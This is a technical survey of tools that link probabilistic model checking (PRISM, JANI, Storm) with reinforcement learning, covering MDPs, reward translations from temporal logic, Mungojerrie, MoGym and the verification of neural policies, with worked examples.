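# Connecting formal verification models with reinforcement learning: tools, benchmark coverage and what they add to ordinary evaluation

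## Markov decision processes, policies and model checking

Probabilistic model checking is a branch of formal verification, which establishes properties of systems from mathematical descriptions of them. Users describe a system that involves chance, such as a network protocol or a robot crossing a building, state a requirement, and have a program compute the probability that the system meets it. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and collecting rewards. Both fields usually describe their problems as Markov decision processes. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the verification side back to algorithms of the 1980s for checking randomised programs, and reports a growing exchange with planning and reinforcement learning, most visibly in robotics.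 Several tools now connect the two fields by training an agent on a verification model and then using a model checker to measure how well the trained agent does.

### Models and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a finite set of actions. For each state and each action available there, it gives a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution does not depend on earlier states or actions. Modellers usually add labels, which attach names such as "goal" or "hazard" to states, and rewards, which attach numbers to states or actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) uses the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell the robot can choose to go east or southeast. If it tries to go east, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with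 probability 0.4.

The robot's next position is uncertain because it depends on whether the robot tries to move east or southeast and on whether the move succeeds. The model includes the probability that a move succeeds, but it only lists the possible directions, without probabilities for choosing them. Verification researchers call this kind of unspecified choice nondeterminism. It often represents an agent's decisions, but it can also represent an attacker's moves or the order in which two programs on the same machine run.

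A policy is a rule for choosing among the actions that an MDP leaves open. Verification papers also call it a "strategy" or "adversary". In general, a policy may depend on the whole history and may choose actions at random. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a study of how blood banks order platelets, uses the simplest kind, which maps the agent's current observation to one action, and computes this mapping with a neural network. Once a policy π has fixed an action in every state, only the random transitions remain. They form the induced Markov chain, in which the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the MDP's probability of that move under action π(s).

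### A four-state example

Gross illustrates these definitions with a very small model, written in the input language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. It has four states:

| State | Action | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | a0 | 1 (0.7) or 2 (0.3) |
| 0 (start) | a1 | 1 (0.4) or 3 (0.6) |
| 1 | a0 | 2 (0.8) or 3 (0.2) |
| 2 (goal) | end | 2 (1.0) |
| 3 (failure) | end | 3 (1.0) |

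Gross labels state 3 "empty", the platelet study's term for running out of stock. States 2 and 3 are absorbing, which means that a process that enters either one stays there. Action a0 is the only one available in state 1, so the only real choice is in state 0.

The calculation runs backwards from the end. From state 1 the process reaches the goal with probability 0.8. A policy that chooses a0 in state 0 either gets to the goal at once (0.3) or goes through state 1 (0.7), so its chance of success is

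0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86.

A policy that chooses a1 can succeed only by way of state 1, which gives

0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

A policy that always picks a0 in state 0 fails with probability 0.14, and one that never picks it fails with probability 0.68. A policy may also randomise. If it picks a0 with probability q, it succeeds with probability 0.32 + 0.54q, which is 0.59 for a fair coin. The model alone therefore gives only a range of success probabilities, from 0.32 to 0.86, and getting a single value requires a policy that resolves the choice in state 0. Replacing the open choice with a coin flip gives the success probability of the coin-flipping policy only.

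### Requirements, and what a model checker returns

The requirement in this example is a reach-avoid objective, which means reaching a goal state without first entering a bad one. It is written ¬bad U goal, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The "avoid" condition is redundant in the four-state model because no path leads out of the failure state. It matters in a grid where a robot could cross a hazard and still reach the goal, because the objective excludes every such run.

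Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) sets bounds on the probability that such conditions hold. The formula P≥0.8 [¬empty U goal] means that the probability of reaching the goal without running empty first is at least 0.8. Operators such as U and F ("eventually") can also have a step limit, so P<0.05 [F≤200 empty] means that the probability of running empty within 200 steps is below 5%. PRISM and similar tools extend the logic with expected values, such as the expected number of steps to the goal.

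A model checker takes a model and a property, and returns true or false if the property contains a bound, or a number if it contains a question mark. In PRISM's notation, P>0.5 [F "error"] checks whether the probability of eventually reaching an error state from the initial state is greater than 0.5, and P=? [F "error"] returns that probability. For an MDP, the user asks for Pmin=? or Pmax=?, the lowest or highest probability over all policies. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, the program can also produce a policy that attains the value. In the four-state model, the minimum probability of reaching the goal is 0.32 and the maximum is 0.86.

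In standard model checking, an MDP satisfies a property only if every policy does. P≥0.8 [¬empty U goal] is therefore false for the four-state MDP, although it is true for the Markov chain that the a0 policy induces. Determining whether a particular trained agent is good enough requires checking the chain induced by its policy. Checking the full MDP shows how well or badly any agent could do.

Most tools compute these numbers by value iteration. The method gives each goal state the value 1 and every other state 0, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the highest average over its successors that any action gives. In the example, the first round raises state 1 to 0.8 and state 0 to 0.3. The second raises state 0 to the larger of 0.86 and 0.32, and nothing changes after that. The value after k rounds is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps, so a step-bounded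 property needs only a fixed number of rounds. Loops make the unbounded case harder. The robot that keeps trying to go east has succeeded after k attempts with probability 1 − 0.4^k, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the program has to stop at an approximation. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker note that newer variants guarantee how close the result is to the true value. *A storm is Coming* (2017) reports that Storm, another major model checker, offers exact arithmetic as an option. In verification papers, "exact" probabilities are usually exact only up to this kind of numerical precision.

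Model checking is also limited by the size of the model. For reach-avoid objectives, computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables, because each state is a combination of values for all of them. Ten variables with ten values each allow ten billion combinations. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10^10 states, which succeeded because the model was regular enough for a compressed representation, but many models lack that regularity.

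### The Gymnasium loop

Reinforcement learning researchers usually write a simulator instead of specifying transition probabilities, and connect the agent to the simulator through a standard programming interface. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced what became the common interface, along with a collection of benchmark tasks. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes its maintained successor.

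An environment in Gymnasium declares an observation space (what the agent may see) and an action space (what it may do). Its two main functions are reset, which starts an episode and returns the first observation, and step, which carries out one action and returns the next observation, a reward and signals indicating whether the episode has ended. Suppose a programmer wraps the four-state model in this way, with a reward of 1 for entering the goal. Calling reset returns observation 0. Calling step with action a0 might then return observation 1 and reward 0, and a second call might return observation 2, reward 1 and the signal that the episode is over. The agent repeats such episodes thousands of times and adjusts its policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less.

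That sum, called the return, is not a probability, even in this example. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the a0 policy has an expected return of 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.804, but its probability of reaching the goal is still 0.86.

In Gymnasium, an episode terminates when the agent reaches a state that counts as success or failure, and is truncated when a time limit cuts it off although it could have continued. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car. If crossing the line terminates the episode, the agent loses nothing by finishing in a way that would put the car into the wall a moment later. If a time limit interrupts the race instead, the agent learns to drive as though it had to continue. The distinction also matters for verification. A run truncated at 200 steps has reached neither the goal nor a bad state, so it shows that the agent did not reach the goal within 200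 steps, but not whether it ever would.

### Running a simulator and analysing a model

In Gymnasium, the simulation moves forward only through `step`, so the agent and anyone who evaluates it see one outcome at a time. The figure 0.7 in the four-state model may be in the program code, but the interface does not expose it. Gymnasium also has a more mathematical variant with a separate transition function, but even this function computes a next state rather than the probabilities of all next states.

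The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* distinguishes distribution models from sample models. A distribution model describes all possible outcomes and their probabilities, while a sample model produces one outcome, drawn according to those probabilities. For the sum of a dozen dice, a distribution model gives every possible sum with its probability, and a sample model gives the sum from one simulated throw. We can generate samples from a distribution model, but we can only estimate the distribution from samples.

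In the four-state example, a tester who runs the a0 policy for 100 episodes will see roughly 86 successes, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Running 10,000 episodes reduces the margin to about 0.7 points. With the formal model, one multiplication and one addition give the success probability of 0.86. The model also shows that 0.86 is the maximum, so further training cannot improve on it. No number of test runs with one agent could establish this. A model checker can also report the worst case over choices that no agent controls, such as the order in which two processes run, whereas a simulator has to pick some order.

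To get this advantage, someone has to write the model, and the answer applies only to that model. If a real move east succeeds half the time and the modeller wrote 0.6, the model checker will compute a precise probability for a robot that behaves differently from the real one. A simulator has the same weakness, though it is often easier to make a simulator detailed.

### PRISM and JANI

PRISM is the name of both a model checker and its modelling language. A model consists of modules, each with its own variables (Booleans or integers in a finite range) and a list of commands. The first command of the four-state model is `[a0] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2);`. It has an action name in brackets, a condition for when the command applies, and the possible updates with their probabilities. If several commands apply in the same state of an MDP, the choice among them is nondeterministic. The PRISM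 manual shows this with two processes that compete for a shared resource. At the start of the MDP version, either process may move, and the one that moves advances with probability 0.2. If the model is declared as a Markov chain instead, PRISM picks each process with equal probability, so each one advances with probability 0.1. The nondeterminism in this model comes from scheduling, so an agent that controlled one of the processes would not resolve it.

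The developers of several verification tools defined JANI, a format for exchanging models between programs, in 2016 because each tool had its own input language or its own dialect of PRISM's. Budde, Dehnert and colleagues argue in *JANI* that writing a parser for such a language is slow work that earns an academic little credit, and they designed the format to avoid it. A JANI file is in JSON, a plain text format that nearly every programming language can read. It describes a network of automata, each with locations and edges between them. Even a condition like s=0 is stored as an operator with a left and a right side, so no program has to parse a formula. JANI's concepts are those of PRISM, with additions such as more flexible rules for which automata move together. The file can also include the requirements to check. Nobody is supposed to write JANI by hand; converters generate it from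 PRISM and other languages. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* how Storm reads both JANI and PRISM files directly.

Sharing the JANI format has not made all the tools interchangeable. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), Storm does not handle JANI's timed automata, while Momba, a Python library for working with JANI models, handles most timed automata but explores only some of the other model types. The format is also still growing, and *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) adds timers and a new type of model. Within verification, though, JANI has largely succeeded as a common format. The maintainers of the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models for comparing tools, require a JANI version of every entry.

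Reinforcement learning researchers built their own benchmarks, among them Atari games and simulated robots, and standardised on Gymnasium. As Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues describe in *PyDSMC*, the usual benchmarks for agents are black boxes behind the Gymnasium interface, while the established tools for checking agents need a JANI or PRISM file. Turning a formal model into a Gymnasium environment is easier than the reverse. Anyone can sample from a formal model, so putting reset and step around one is mostly a programming task, and the tools MoGym and COOL-MC do it. The reverse requires recovering the probabilities from a program, or writing a new model and arguing that it matches the simulator. This is feasible for the small grid games that come with Gymnasium, such as Frozen Lake, because they have few states and can be set out as a table. An Atari emulator provides no such table, and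 the simulated robots move through continuous states, which a finite MDP can only approximate.

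## Earlier ways of combining formal verification with reinforcement learning

When MoGym's developers presented their tool in 2022, they wrote that they knew of no other work that connects verification models directly with reinforcement learning and lets users analyse different agents on a variety of verification benchmarks. By then, researchers had been combining the two fields for about eight years. Some derived an agent's reward from a formal requirement. Others used learning to speed up a model checker, computed a set of safe policies before training began, or analysed a neural network after training. These methods need different inputs and provide different guarantees. One of the earlier tools, Mungojerrie, comes close to what MoGym's developers described.

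### Requirements as rewards

A programmer who writes a reward by hand can easily reward the wrong behaviour. One alternative is to state the requirement in a logic and have a program derive the reward from it. Researchers mostly use linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes a single run and contains no probabilities. Besides U and F, LTL has the operators X ("in the next step") and G ("always"). The task is to find a policy that maximises the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

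Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of a robot that has to keep returning to each of two offices, written G F office1 ∧ G F office2. A reward for entering an office does not express this, because the robot could collect it by going in and out of the first office forever. Which office the robot should visit next depends on which one it visited last, and its position alone does not show that. An automaton, a small machine that changes state according to the labels of the states the robot passes through, can supply the missing memory. Manganaris and colleagues use an automaton with three states, which it cycles through as the robot visits both offices. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton returns to its first state infinitely often. Automata with this kind of acceptance rule are called Büchi automata.

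To learn with this memory, a tool combines the MDP and the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. When the agent chooses an action, the model moves from s to s′ with its usual probability, while the automaton reads the labels and moves from q to q′. A policy for the product can choose different actions in the same cell, depending on how far the agent has got with its task. The product is at most the size of the model multiplied by that of the automaton, and often smaller because many pairs never occur. In an example from the *Mungojerrie* manual, combining a model with 16 nodes and an automaton with nine states gives a product with 48 nodes.

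Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Mungojerrie*, a paper from 2023, use a gambler as their example. She starts with 5 units, bets up to 3 units at a time on a fair coin and wants to reach 7, but she gives up if her wealth falls to 1 unit for a second time. Her current wealth does not show whether a fall to 1 is the first or the second, so the automaton keeps track of this. The policy that Mungojerrie learned bets 2 units at a wealth of 5, 3 units at 3, and 1 unit at 6. If v5, v3 and v6 are her chances of success from these states, then

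v5 = ½ + ½ v3, v3 = ½ v6 and v6 = ½ + ½ v5,

which gives v5 = 5/7. No policy can do better. The bets are fair, so her expected wealth stays at 5, and reaching 7 with a probability above 5/7 would raise it.

The remaining step is to turn the automaton's acceptance rule into rewards. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) presented what they called the first solution for agents that do not know the transition probabilities. It covers ω-regular requirements, a class of requirements on infinite runs that includes everything LTL can express. A run satisfies the requirement if it takes the automaton's accepting transitions infinitely often. Each time the automaton takes an accepting transition, the episode ends with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the episode ends this way and no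 reward at any other step.

A run that keeps taking accepting transitions eventually collects the reward with probability 1. A run that takes only n of them, and therefore violates the requirement, collects it with probability 1 − ζⁿ. With ζ = 0.99, the default in Mungojerrie, a run that takes only ten accepting transitions still has an almost 10% chance of earning the reward. This error shrinks as ζ approaches 1. If both ζ and the discount factor are close enough to 1, every policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the requirement.

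The required closeness depends on transition probabilities that the agent does not know. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that no learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a fixed number of samples for LTL requirements in general, except those that every run satisfies or violates within a fixed number of steps. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues proposed a similar construction in 2019 for environments where even the labels are uncertain, so that a cell may contain a hazard on one visit and not on the next. Their guarantee also applies only in the limit of unlimited training. Some plausible translations fail even then. Mungojerrie includes a 2014 translation for comparison that, according to the tool's manual, may produce incorrect results. A correct reward therefore does not guarantee that a particular training run produces a good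 policy, so someone still has to check the policy.

### Mungojerrie

Mungojerrie combines several of these reward translations with learning algorithms and a probabilistic model checker. *Mungojerrie* (2021), a preprint, describes version 1.0, and the 2023 paper describes version 1.1. The user supplies a model in the PRISM language and a requirement, either as an automaton or as an LTL formula that an external program translates. The model can be an MDP or a game in which an opponent controls some states. During training, the learner receives only states and rewards, through an interface modelled on Gym's. After training, the tool forms the Markov chain that the learned policy induces on the product, and the model checker computes the probability that this chain satisfies the requirement.

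Version 1.0 offered three learning algorithms: Q-learning, Double Q-learning and Sarsa(λ). Each keeps a Q-table, which stores an estimate of the future return for every action in every state. Version 1.1 added Differential Q-learning, which maximises the average reward per step. None of the four uses a neural network.

The manual's 16-node example shows why it is useful to check a policy after training. The best possible policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1, but after 5,000 episodes of Q-learning, the model checker computed a probability of 0.5 for the learned policy. Another 5,000 episodes, starting from the saved table, raised it to 1. Only 700 episodes were needed when a handwritten three-state automaton replaced the generated nine-state one. By default, Mungojerrie treats all actions whose estimated values are within 1% of the best as equally good and checks a policy that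 mixes them, so these probabilities may not describe the policy that takes only the best action in the table.

Hahn and colleagues used the tool to compare their 2019 reward scheme with a 2020 variant that gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition instead of only when the episode ends. The task was to steer two robots safely across a slippery grid. The researchers kept training short, varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration, and averaged ten runs for each setting. The 32,000 runs took about 79 hours of processor time. Under some settings, the variant consistently produced policies that succeed with probability 1, while the 2019 scheme did not. The researchers also converted the Q-table's estimate for the initial state into a probability of success. Under the variant, this estimate was always too low. Under the 2019 scheme, it was sometimes too high and sometimes too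 low, even for policies with a high probability of success. The researchers needed the model checker to see how large these errors were.

Another experiment compared two automata for the same formula, F G x ∨ G F y, which means "from some point on always x, or y again and again". One automaton requires the agent to commit to the first alternative and does not let it go back, and the other lets it go back. The model consists of two long chains, in which the agent sees mostly one of the labels for a long time and then only the other. Under the default settings, averaged over 1,000 runs, agents that could not go back had not learned the optimal policy after 20,000 episodes, though they do learn it with enough training. The two automata accept the same sequences of labels, so the requirement alone does not determine how hard it is to learn.

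### Learning inside a verifier

Most model checkers compute probabilities by value iteration, which updates every state of a model, including states that hardly affect the answer. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2014 how ideas from reinforcement learning can avoid much of this work. Their method simulates runs from the initial state and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable probability for each state it visits. At each choice, it takes the action with the highest upper bound, and after each run it updates the bounds along the path. It stops when the two bounds for the initial state are close enough.

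In the four-state model of the previous section, states 0 and 1 each start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. Suppose the first run takes a0 and passes through state 1. Updating state 1 from its successors sets both its bounds to 0.8. Updating state 0 then sets both its bounds to 0.86, which completes the computation. In a large model, the same procedure may leave most states unvisited and still give a correct interval, although loops in which a policy could stay forever need special treatment. The researchers also gave a version for when the program can only simulate the model. Its result is correct with a confidence that the user chooses, provided the user can supply limits on the model's size and on its smallest transition probability.

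Either version's result describes the model and its best policy. A user can compare an already trained agent with this optimum, but the method does not take the agent as input.

Uppaal Stratego, which David, Jensen and colleagues presented in 2015, uses verification to limit what a learner may do. Its models are timed games, in which clocks measure time and a controller and an environment each make some of the choices. The tool first computes a permissive policy, which can allow several actions in a state. This one allows every action that keeps the system safe whatever the environment does. The tool then assumes the environment behaves randomly and learns from simulated runs which allowed actions have the lowest expected cost. For a cruise control, the first stage would rule out accelerating whenever the car in front could brake hard enough to make a collision unavoidable. The second stage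 could then look for a policy that keeps the average distance between the cars short.

The safety guarantee holds even if the learning goes badly, because the learner can only choose among safe actions. The learned policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, however. In its 2015 form, Uppaal Stratego trained its own policies on models in Uppaal's format, so it could not be used to test agents trained elsewhere. A shield applies a similar idea to agents trained by other programs, blocking unsafe actions while the agent is training or running.

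*Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) also puts verification before training, but uses a much coarser model. *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-critical Applications* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) sets out a plan in which an engineer and an expert in the application first describe the problem as an abstract MDP. Probabilistic model checking, with PRISM as part of the tool chain, then finds abstract policies that satisfy the constraints, such as a limit on the probability of failure. The user selects one with an acceptable trade-off between the remaining goals, and the learner may explore only within that policy.

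For the flag-collecting robot, one of their test problems, an abstract policy might fix the order in which the robot visits the rooms and leave the individual steps to the learner. The abstract model is small enough to check, and the method can handle constraints on safety, reliability and performance that are difficult to write as a limit on reward. However, the guarantee applies only to the abstract MDP. If the expert has underestimated the risk of crossing a room, the final agent will exceed the risk limit even though its abstract policy passed the check.

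### Checking a network one decision at a time

A large branch of research verifies the neural network as a mathematical function, without including the environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by whether they give absolute or probabilistic guarantees, how strong those guarantees are, and whether they cover single decisions or whole runs. It also records how easily each method can be used on an existing agent. It describes the tools for verifying single decisions as the most mature.

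Such a tool takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and must determine whether any input in X leads to an output in Y. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. Its network scores three actions, going forward, left or right, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. X contains the sensor readings for this situation and all readings that differ from them by at most a given amount of noise. For every input in X, left or right must score higher than forward.

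Some tools search directly for an input that violates the requirement and return it if one exists, which is useful for debugging. However, the problem is NP-hard, and the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Other tools calculate bounds on the outputs. Suppose the score for forward always lies between 0.1 and 0.6 on X, and the score for left between 0.7 and 1.2. Left then always scores higher, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in X. If the lower bound for left were 0.5, the ranges would overlap and the result would be inconclusive, because the bounds are usually wider than the true ranges. The tool would then split X into smaller sets and calculate the bounds for each.

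This approach works with networks from almost any training method, as long as the tool supports their architecture. Most tools handle simple feedforward networks, and many also handle convolutional ones. Newer methods look for the whole region of inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, so that developers know where to retrain. Marzari and colleagues report that computing this region exactly for an aircraft collision-avoidance task took 6,352 seconds. A sampling method covered 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

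A network that passes every check of this kind may still fail over several steps. For example, a car is moving three cells per step, with four free cells between it and a wall, and can change its speed by one before each move. If it keeps its speed, it moves three cells without hitting anything, so the decision passes a check for collisions in the current step. But only one free cell is left, and the car hits the wall in the next step even if it brakes to a speed of two. If it had braked at once, it would have moved two cells, then one, and stopped with one cell to spare. To reject the first decision, the verifier needs a model of how the car moves.

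Small risks can also add up. If every action has a 1% chance of causing an accident, each one meets a limit of 1% per step, but the chance of an accident within 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A reach-avoid objective covers the whole run, so checking it requires a model of the environment as well as the network.

### Abstracting the agent together with its environment

Including the environment is difficult when its states are continuous, because there are infinitely many of them. One approach that Marzari and colleagues describe starts from a set of initial states and calculates, step by step, a region that is certain to contain every state the system can reach. If the region never includes an unsafe state, the policy is safe. But the calculation's errors accumulate, so after many steps the region may be too large to prove anything.

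*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) studies policies in which a neural network assigns a probability to each action and the agent chooses at random according to those probabilities. Developers use such policies to make agents less predictable to an adversary, to break symmetries or to manage trade-offs. The method divides the continuous state space into regions and calculates the lowest and highest probability the network can give each action in each region. This produces an interval MDP, a finite model with ranges instead of exact transition probabilities. Bacci and Parker built on PRISM's model checking engines to analyse these models.

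Suppose the network accelerates with a probability between 0.10 and 0.15 in some region, accelerating causes a crash, and the car otherwise stays in the region. The analysis has to assume the worst value at each step, so its upper bound on the probability of a crash within two steps is 1 − 0.85², or about 0.28. If the network accelerates with probability 0.10 in nearly all of the region's states, the true probability of a crash is about 0.19. Splitting the region gives narrower ranges and a tighter bound, but also a larger model.

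The bound holds for every starting state in the region, which no number of simulated runs could establish. The method also accepts networks trained by other programs. But for each task, researchers have to prepare the environment's equations in a form the method can analyse. It does not use the existing collections of PRISM and JANI models. Marzari and colleagues note that methods for whole runs still lack standard benchmarks. Their comparison table includes neither Mungojerrie nor MoGym, although both tools work with models that would allow such comparisons.

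### Building a Markov chain for a single study

Researchers can also model a trained agent's behaviour as a Markov chain and check it with an existing model checker. Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) did this in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* for a Q-learning agent on a 6 × 6 grid. The agent had to cross to the opposite corner while a learning adversary tried to collide with it. An episode ended at the goal, after a collision or after 100 steps. The researchers trained one agent without a defence and three with different defences. After 2,000 episodes, they built a chain for each agent from its Q-function and 100 further episodes, then checked the chain in PRISM.

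One agent received an additional reward that depended on its distance to the goal. PRISM returned a probability of 0.1 that this agent would reach the goal within 100 steps and 1 that it would reach it eventually. For the other three agents, both probabilities were 0. One of these three had almost no collisions at the end of training because its algorithm replaced any action that led to the adversary with the next best one. Avoiding the adversary kept it from reaching the goal, so its collision rate alone made it seem far better than it was. Its falling cumulative reward was another sign of this problem.

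The probabilities are exact for the chains, which describe the agents only roughly. Each chain has 36 states, one for each position of the agent, and omits the adversary's position, even though the agent's next move depends on whether the adversary is nearby. The probability of 1 for eventually reaching the goal is also hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which about 5% of that agent's episodes were still ending in collisions and every episode stopped after 100 steps. A tool that derives the chain automatically from a complete model and a policy would avoid such discrepancies.

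### Was MoGym the first direct connection?

The MoGym developers' statement combines three conditions: a direct connection between verification models and reinforcement learning, the ability to analyse different agents, and a variety of verification benchmarks. The comparison below covers the earlier approaches.

| Approach | Agents | Description of the environment | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
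| Mungojerrie | Built-in tabular learners | PRISM model | Probability that the learned policy satisfies an ω-regular requirement |
| Model checking with learning (2014) | None, finds its own policy | MDP, or a simulator for it | Bounds on the best achievable probability |
| Uppaal Stratego (2015) | Built-in learners | Timed game in Uppaal's format | Safety against any behaviour of the environment |
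| Verified abstract policies (2017) | A learner that has to stay within the abstract policy | Abstract MDP by an expert | Constraints hold in the abstract MDP |
| Verification of single decisions | Trained neural networks | None | No unsafe output for any input in a given set |
| Interval abstraction (2022) | Neural networks that choose at random | Equations for each task | Upper bound on the probability of failure |
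| Hand-built chain (2021) | Four Q-learning agents | Chain for one grid | Probabilities for that chain |

Mungojerrie is the only serious counterexample. By June 2021, it could train three kinds of learner directly on a PRISM model and compute the exact probability that each resulting policy meets its requirement. It also accepted a wider range of requirements than MoGym, which supports only reach-avoid objectives. The MoGym paper does not cite Mungojerrie.

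It is less clear how well Mungojerrie could handle outside agents. The 2021 preprint describes adding another learning algorithm as easy, because the program keeps the learner separate from the reward scheme. Hahn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the Gym-like interface was meant to allow integration with off-the-shelf algorithms. For *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, other researchers built a custom version with a different learning-rate schedule and ran all 15 combinations of five reward schemes and three learners. But these learners came with Mungojerrie, so the experiment shows that outsiders could modify the program and is little evidence of how well it could connect to a separate agent. Mungojerrie is also written in C++, and its Gym-like interface is not the Python interface that most reinforcement learning libraries expect. A user with a neural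 agent would probably have had to write a bridge between the two.

According to its manual, Mungojerrie can also load a policy from a text file that lists one action for each state, reduce the model to the corresponding Markov chain and check that chain. Someone could therefore check a neural network's policy exactly by querying the network in every state of the product and writing its choices to such a file. This would work for small models, but the option is intended for policies in Mungojerrie's own format, and the manual gives no example with a neural network.

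The 2023 version of Mungojerrie came with more than 100 benchmarks, while MoGym's developers tried four models and trained successful agents on two of them. But many of Mungojerrie's examples were written for research on reward schemes. For instance, the case studies for *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* include versions of Frozen Lake, a windy grid and a pair of long chains. Mungojerrie reads the PRISM language, so it can in principle also load models from the verification community, but its parser accepts only part of the language. For example, the parser rejects models with several initial states or with states that have no outgoing transition. Mungojerrie also stores every state and transition explicitly, which limits the size of the models it can handle.

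The 2022 statement is therefore defensible if it refers to a ready-made way of training and checking arbitrary agents, including neural networks, on existing verification benchmarks. But Mungojerrie had directly connected verification models with reinforcement learning a year earlier, for tabular agents, so the statement is wrong if it claims the first such connection. Later in 2022, COOL-MC combined neural agents with exact checking on PRISM models.

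## Turning a verification model into a training environment

MoGym, presented at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2022, has one part for training and one for checking. The training part, Momba Gym, belongs to the Momba library. It reads a JANI file and creates an environment with the usual reset and step functions, so a learning program written for OpenAI Gym needs no changes to train on a verification model.

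The user creates the environment with a single function call. The call requires the network of automata from the file, the automaton the agent will control, and the name of a reach-avoid property stored in the file. Momba's documentation also lists optional settings for actions, observations, rewards and the model's own parameters. These settings can change the problem considerably. With some of the defaults, an agent may be unable to solve a task that is easy in the original model.

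### One controlled automaton in a network

In a JANI network, an automaton's edge can have a label and lead to several destinations with given probabilities. Automata can synchronise on a shared label, taking their edges with that label together as one transition of the network.

In MoGym, the agent controls exactly one automaton, and the trained neural network resolves that automaton's nondeterminism, according to the tool's documentation. MoGym's developers illustrate this with a network of two automata. The controlled automaton offers a choice between edges labelled α and β. In the other automaton, the α edge always leads to location b, while the β edge leads there with probability 0.2. The target is a combined state with the controlled automaton in location y and the other in b.

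The automata synchronise, so when the agent chooses α in its own automaton, the other also takes α, and the network reaches the target with probability 1.0. If the agent chooses β, the probability is 0.2. An untrained agent that picks each edge half the time succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. After training, it should choose α every time.

When the agent calls `step`, Momba Gym finds the edge for the chosen action and a transition of the network that includes this edge. It draws one of the transition's outcomes according to the model's probabilities, then keeps simulating until the agent has another decision to make or the run ends. One environment step can therefore cover several model transitions. If two other automata each move once between the agent's decisions, the 200 transitions allowed by a property such as F≤200 contain only about 67 decisions. A training limit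 of 200 steps would then be about three times as long as the property's limit.

### Actions and observations

A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so Momba Gym must translate the automaton's edges and variables into this form. The user can have the agent choose edges by index (the default) or by label. Momba's *Model Exploration* uses a small game in which a player runs along a track and can move left, move right or stay in the same lane. A move to the side succeeds with probability 0.6, and otherwise the player runs straight ahead. The player starts in the leftmost lane, so choosing left there causes a crash with probability 0.6.

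In this game, the agent can choose by label, from left, right and stay, or by index, from numbers that stand for edges. Labels are helpful when they describe what an action does, as they do here. But in many verification models they mainly synchronise automata, and MoGym's developers suspect that such action spaces caused training to fail on two of their benchmarks.

There are three options for what the agent observes:

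- only the global variables, which all automata share (the default);
- the global variables and the controlled automaton's local variables;
- all variables that are part of the model's state, including the local variables of other automata.

In the running game, the player's position is global, while two local variables record whether the player has won or crashed. Hiding them does no harm if a win or a crash ends the episode. In other models, the default can make the task impossible. Suppose a robot has to walk down a corridor, pick up a parcel and bring it back. If its position is global but a local variable records whether it has the parcel, the agent sees the same observations on the way there and on the way back. A policy that maps each observation to one action then always moves in the same direction from a given position, so it never completes the task. With the second option, the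 agent can succeed every time.

A model checker computes the maximum probability over policies that can use the full state. For the parcel robot, this maximum is 1 even if the trained agent succeeds with probability 0. Further training would not close this gap, because the observation setting causes it.

### Episode endings and unavailable actions

Momba Gym derives the end of an episode and the reward from the reach-avoid property. Besides the states that the property excludes, a dead end counts as bad, meaning a state that is not a goal and has no transition leading out of it. Momba's *Generic Explorer* lists four reward values, which the user can change:

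| Event | Default reward |
|---|---|
| The agent reaches a goal state | 100 |
| The agent reaches a bad state or dead end | −100 |
| The agent takes a valid action that leads to neither | 0 |
| The agent chooses an action that is not available | −100 |

The last value is necessary because the network has an output for every action in every state, including actions that are unavailable there. In the four-state model from the first section, for example, a1 is available in state 0 but not in state 1. The network still calculates a score for a1 in state 1, and this score may be the highest. The penalty teaches the agent to avoid such choices. But because the penalty is the same as for a failure, a low return can mean either that the agent often enters bad states or that it often picks unavailable actions.

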